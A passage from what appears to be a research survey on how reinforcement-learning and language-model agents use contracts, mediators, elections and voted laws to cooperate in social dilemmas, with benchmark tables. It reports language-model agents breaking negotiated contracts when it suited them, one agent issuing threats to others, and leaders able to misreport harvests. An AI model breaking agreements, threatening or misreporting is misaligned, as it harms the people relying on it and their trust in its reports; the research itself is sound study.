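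Some of these failures follow directly from fixed settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, LIO could pay at most 3 and MATE's tokens were worth 1. When rewards start at ten times their original size, an agent gains 10 by defecting, which neither method can offset. When rewards grow steadily, the gain from defecting exceeds LIO's limit halfway through training. Someone would have to reset the limits, which is a real practical disadvantage, but we can learn little from these failures about how well agents learn to choose payments. The limits cannot explain LIO's difficulties when rewards shrink, where the likelier cause is that a learned payment function needs time and experience to adapt.

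### Agents that do not report their gains

DRIVE's main weakness is that it relies on agents to report honestly. Altmann and colleagues show that when one of two players defects and the other cooperates, the defector keeps the full temptation payoff (3 in the running example) if it does not report its reward or if the cooperator does not reply.

They argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by staying silent, because it gives up the benefits of mutual adjustment. This is unconvincing for two players. An agent that silently defects against a cooperator earns 3, instead of the 2 it would earn by cooperating, and there is no adjustment to miss when both cooperate. A selfish agent that could choose whether to report would therefore defect and say nothing, so the players would face the original dilemma again when deciding whether to follow the protocol.

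Larger groups are more robust to missing replies, because a defector that reports its reward is still penalised if at least one neighbour replies honestly. The size of the penalty depends on the worst-off neighbour, so adding agents does not reduce it. False replies could still cause an innocent agent to be penalised. Altmann and colleagues also acknowledge that no method based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. DRIVE is better suited to agents whose designers can enforce the protocol than to independent agents that can ignore it.

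### Proposing and accepting contracts

Contracts let agents choose whether to change the incentives. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, one agent proposes a contract before the game, and the others accept or reject it. The contract specifies transfers of reward that depend on what happens during play. The transfers are binding if everyone accepts; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

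The paper proves that, when agents can observe everything and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. This is stronger than the result for Geffner and colleagues' staged promises, where a good equilibrium exists but mutual defection can also remain an equilibrium.

A single round of the running example shows why. Suppose the proposer offers a contract with two terms. If both players cooperate, the other player pays the proposer 0.99. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator 3. The table lists the proposer's payoff first.

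| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer cooperates** | 2.99, 1.01 | 3, 0 |
| **Proposer defects** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant for both. The other player earns 1.01 by accepting and 1 by rejecting, so it accepts. If the players would otherwise reach any outcome with a total payoff below 4, the proposer could offer a similar contract and keep the difference. The second player decides after seeing a definite offer, so the players cannot get stuck in mutual defection through each expecting the other to refuse.

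The proposer also keeps nearly all the gain. Without a contract each player earns 1, and with one the proposer earns almost 3 while the other still earns about 1. So a selfish proposer does not prevent efficient cooperation, but makes the payoffs very unequal. The procedure depends on there being only one proposer. If both players could make offers at once, the problems that Jackson and Wilkie found with simultaneous promises could return.

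The experiments cover the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a public goods game, as well as longer games that simulate traffic, pollution and a shared resource, with groups of two, four and eight agents. The paper reports that modern learning algorithms reached socially optimal behaviour when they could use contracts.

The agents had to learn which contract to propose, whether to accept it and how to play under it, but the researchers designed the set of available contracts for each game by hand. This can make the problem much easier. For instance, if every available contract fines the harmful action, the proposer only has to find a suitable fine, without working out which action causes the harm or how to describe it.

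A larger set of contracts demands less of the designers but gives the agents more to explore. An agent can judge a proposed contract only by how everyone plays under it, and early in training they play badly under every contract. The later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), treats this as the main trade-off. It shows that larger sets of contracts allow higher total rewards even when agents can observe only part of the environment, although in that case they are no longer guaranteed to reach the best possible total. It also introduces a training method intended to make exploration easier.

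Simpler agreements, such as sharing earnings, leave agents less to learn. Willis, Du and colleagues describe work by Gemp and colleagues in which agents learn how much of each other's losses to share. Deng and Conitzer describe another approach, disarmament, in which a player commits not to use some of its strategies. This improves outcomes without payments between players, but it cannot resolve every social dilemma.

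### Mediators that have to attract players

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov and colleagues used policy gradients to train a mediator and the agents at the same time. The agents had one extra action, delegating to the mediator, and had to learn when to use it. The mediator had to learn how to act for the agents that delegated. It was trained to maximise the total reward, subject to constraints that encouraged agents to delegate.

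Without those constraints, players may refuse to delegate. In the running example, a mediator that maximises only the total payoff cooperates on behalf of a lone delegator even when the other player defects, because payoffs of 0 and 3 add up to more than 1 and 1. Delegating to this mediator is therefore the same as always cooperating.

The table compares three mediators early in training, when the other player chooses at random between delegating, cooperating and defecting. Each entry is a player's average payoff.

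| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained mediator that moves at random** | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| **Mediator that always cooperates** | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| **Mediator that cooperates only if both delegate** | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

A naive learner would delegate only to the third mediator. The constraints push the mediator towards such a plan by requiring delegation to be worthwhile for the players. But if the agents stop trying the mediator while it still moves at random, they may never discover that it has improved, and it will have few chances to learn what to do when both players delegate.

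Here the agents learn to use an institution, and the mediator's training determines how that institution works. Unlike a contract proposer, the mediator does not need to keep any of the gains, but someone has to build it and give it a goal the players will trust. Ivanov and colleagues tested their method in matrix games and repeated games, which are much smaller than Cleanup or Harvest.

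## Do language-model agents design rules that support cooperation?

Capable language models usually write contracts and mediator plans that make cooperation stable if researchers tell them what kind of rule to write and enforce it at no cost. They do worse when they have to keep their own promises, or when a rule that helps the group would hurt one of its members. Agents that start without an institution often discuss rules, but there is little evidence that these rules change their behaviour.

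### Proposing, approving and signing

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, is the most systematic test so far. It uses four single-round dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the running payoffs.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each has a reason to undercut.
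- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A second player who keeps the returns from a full investment earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it, and contributions grow by half before the group shares them.

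The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

The players faced each dilemma on its own and with several devices. Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with the δ of 0.8 and the three-round memory mentioned earlier. Under reputation, partners changed every round and each player saw its new partner's record. In a fuller version, each player also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

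With contracts and mediators, the models had to design the terms themselves:

1. Every player proposed a contract or a mediator. A contract was a list with one whole number per action, which a player who took that action would receive from the others, or pay them if the number was negative. A mediator was a plan that named one action for each possible number of delegating players.
2. Every player approved as many of the proposals as it liked. The one with the most approvals won, and chance broke ties.
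3. The players decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if all of them signed. With a mediator, they instead chose between delegating and making their own move.

### How much each device helped

The table shows average payoffs across all combinations of models, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
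|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No device** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In theory, all these devices can support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models used them. Contracts have the highest average, but almost all their lead over mediators comes from the public goods game. In the trust game, plain repetition did better than either contracts or mediators.

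Reputation did worst, and more information made it less effective. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. A higher chance of future rounds (δ) did not help either, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9. With repetition, δ made little difference, which is less surprising because all the values tested were above both thresholds for this game.

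### Which proposals made cooperation stable

Contracts must reward cooperation more in some games than in others. Let d be how much more a contract pays a player for cooperating than for defecting. In the public goods game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.5, so d = 1 is enough to make contributing dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other player does, so d must exceed 1, which means at least 2 because contracts use whole numbers. In the trust game, the second player gains 10 by keeping the returns, so d must be at least 10.

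The models' success rates fell in the same order. Their contracts made cooperation dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude succeeded 83% of the time and the other models 50% to 67%. A proposer loses nothing by choosing a very large d, because the payments cancel when everyone cooperates, so the failures in the trust game probably came from misjudging how much the second player could gain rather than from reluctance to pay.

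Qwen accounted for most of the failures in the prisoner's dilemma. Its contracts made cooperation an equilibrium but not dominant, which can happen in this format only if d is exactly 1, the same borderline case as a side payment of 1. Claude's contracts in the traveller's dilemma had a similar weakness.

A mediator is easier to design in a two-player game with two actions, because only four plans are possible. The plan that works is to cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does, so a random choice would succeed a quarter of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the models' mediators made delegation by both players a cooperative equilibrium.

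Success rates were about 22% lower in the other two games, the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's mediators often failed in both, Qwen's often failed in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game. With three players, a mediator can also fail by cooperating when only two of them delegate, because the third can then defect and earn 2 instead of 1.5.

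Bad proposals did limited damage because the players could vote for better ones. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players then signed the winning contract even more often. These models seem to be better at recognising good rules than at writing them, and a group needs only one player who can write a good rule.

Even when the mediator was good, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to it. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant strategy but still chose at random, in order to remain unpredictable.

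### What happens when people switch to the models that earn more

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually moving to the models that earned the most. They applied replicator dynamics to the measured payoffs for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of all six configurations. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 with mediators and from 0.80 to 1.00 with contracts. Without any such device, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

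The scores move in opposite directions because cooperating raises an agent's score only when a device rewards it. Without a device, GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games. It averaged 0.72 in the prisoner's dilemma, while every other configuration averaged more than 1. As users abandoned GPT-4o, the others lost the points they had been gaining by exploiting it.

With a mediator, GPT-4o also earned less than the others, this time because it often failed to delegate. It averaged 1.31 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2.00 for Gemini without reasoning. Once players that often fail to delegate are rare, players mostly meet partners who delegate, and everyone earns close to 2.

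A model's early success may not last. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, probably because it had profited from partners that later became rare.

This is encouraging evidence that cooperation can survive competition between models when a suitable device is in place. But no model learned anything in these simulations. Only the models' shares changed, so a score near 1 means just that the surviving models among the six cooperate with each other.

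### Capability and the limits of the evidence

The oldest model, GPT-4o, was the weakest with both mediators and contracts, which fits the idea that designing and using rules takes some ability. The ranking of the other models is less clear. Gemini did about as well without reasoning as with it. Claude wrote the best contracts for the trust game, but its average score with contracts was 0.56, below Qwen's 0.78.

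Payoffs are a poor measure of design skill here because contracts move points between players. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's score varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. The six configurations differ in age, size and developer, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of general ability.

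The agents' task was also quite narrow. The researchers decided that there would be a contract or a mediator, fixed its format and enforced it without charge, so the agents only filled in the terms. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

The position paper *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) raises the more basic objection that language-model agents have nothing to gain or lose, so their behaviour in such games is not really cooperation or defection. This matters if the aim is to learn about human societies, but less for agents that act for people or companies, because the user gains or loses from the outcome and an instruction to maximise points is a reasonable stand-in for the user's interests.

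### Negotiated terms and broken promises

Free enforcement hides the problem that agents may break their agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language, then chose whether to carry them out, and often broke them when it suited them. Forbidding violations in the prompt, or having the agents deal with each other repeatedly, made violations less common but often lowered the agents' payoffs substantially.

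The agents also negotiated poorly. They got less value from their contracts than a simple gradual-concession rule did, and they left out conditions that would have covered different circumstances. The models in CoopEval did not face these difficulties because their contracts were short lists of numbers and the program collected every payment.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also lets agents write their own terms, in formats ranging from formal to natural language. The agents in its bargaining task did poorly when their positions were unequal. Three of CoopEval's four dilemmas are symmetric, and most models struggled to write a good contract only in the asymmetric one, the trust game. Unequal players have to work out what each of them needs, rather than adopting the same rule for everyone as equal players can.

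### Electing a leader

A group can also organise itself through leadership. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share a renewable resource of up to 100 units. In each of six cycles, the agents privately decide how much to harvest, and what remains is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. If fewer than about 5 units remain, the resource is gone and the game ends.

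In groups with elections, four of the eight agents were candidates. The researchers gave each candidate a personality, from altruistic to competitive. The candidates wrote policies, the other agents voted, and the winner's policy guided the next harvest, though any agent could ignore it. Only the leader saw how much each agent had taken, and could misreport it.

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and the resource lasted 128.6% longer. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when the researchers told the agents to be truthful.

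| | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Groups that survived all 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No leader** | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| **Elected leader** | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| **Permanent leader, average** | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| **Permanent prosocial leader** | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| **Permanent competitive leader** | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

A permanent leader who cared about the group did better than elected leaders. But elections usually kept bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes. This is useful when nobody knows in advance who would lead well.

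However, the comparison with leaderless groups probably overstates the effect of leadership. The leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, whereas most of the groups with elections included at least two candidates told to care about others. GPT-4o's altruistic candidates each took only about 3 to 5 units per cycle, below the sustainable 6.25 per agent, and this restraint would have preserved the resource even if nobody followed the leader. The researchers also set up the elections, so the agents chose leaders and policies but did not design the system.

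### Writing and voting on laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives agents more freedom. Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. They can propose laws, written as short Python programs, that limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. The software tests each law, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority runs automatically from then on.

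Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each. In the easiest version, the lake can supply 50 fish a round and the group needs 35. The share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This result is promising but uncertain, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21).

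Laws barely helped when fish were scarce. In the harshest version of the game, the lake's yield falls to 28 a round, which is not enough for five agents. No group without laws avoided starvation, and only 2.5% of groups with laws did. The agents thought of expelling members to reduce demand, but rarely voted for it. The table covers the 2,171 laws they proposed under standard conditions across all versions of the game.

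| | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Catch limits** | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| **Welfare payments** | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| **Expulsion, with the member named on the ballot** | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| **Expulsion that would take effect only later** | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-interest explains only part of this. In the harshest version, agents voted for a law 6% of the time when it would expel them and only 18% of the time when it would spare them.

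The agents' votes depended heavily on how the law was presented. When Rehm put versions of one expulsion law to a vote, 8% of votes favoured it if the ballot named the member who would be expelled immediately, compared with 55% if the expulsion would come later. Showing the agents the full program did not close this gap. Most of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it.

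In the harshest version, extended reasoning and a shared treasury that started with 100 units each raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, while all eleven that succeeded with extended reasoning expelled someone.

Rehm notes that the benefit of reasoning contrasts with earlier reports that reasoning models cooperate less. Both results can be right, because free riding in a public goods game benefits the individual, while here everyone may starve if the group does nothing. The groups that reasoned also passed nearly three times as many laws. But a group counts as successful even if it has expelled some members, so the measure shows that reasoning helped groups survive and doesn't show that it made them treat all their members well.

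Letting agents punish does not guarantee cooperation either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment raises contributions in groups of people but lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most.

### Starting without an institution

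In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied some procedure for making rules. Studies without such a procedure mostly record what the agents say. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with no preset hierarchy, and counted 99,952 mentions of governance within a few days. The paper describes these as spontaneous institutions, but the agents may only have talked about governance, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing about politics.

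*TerraLingua* (2026) places agents in a simulated world where they can leave lasting texts for each other. In one text, an agent ordered all beings to report to a particular location and threatened those who did not comply. This is an attempt to make a rule and back it with a sanction, but other agents have little reason to obey unless they expect someone to carry out the threat.

*SCARCE* (2026) offers better evidence because it classifies what agents do over many rounds of a coding task. It counts a behaviour as institutional only if the agents discovered the rule themselves. Claude Opus 5 used reputation in 30% of rounds and reciprocity in 19%. The other three large models used reciprocity in 13% to 21% of rounds. Among four smaller models, *SCARCE* reports reciprocity only for gpt-oss-120b, which used it in 4% of rounds.

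This pattern suggests that more capable models are more likely to develop such practices without instructions. But the figures come from a single run, and the environment already included a bidding system that the agents could use to negotiate. The frequencies also do not show whether these practices left the group better off. Testing that would require comparing the group with similar agents that could not use them.
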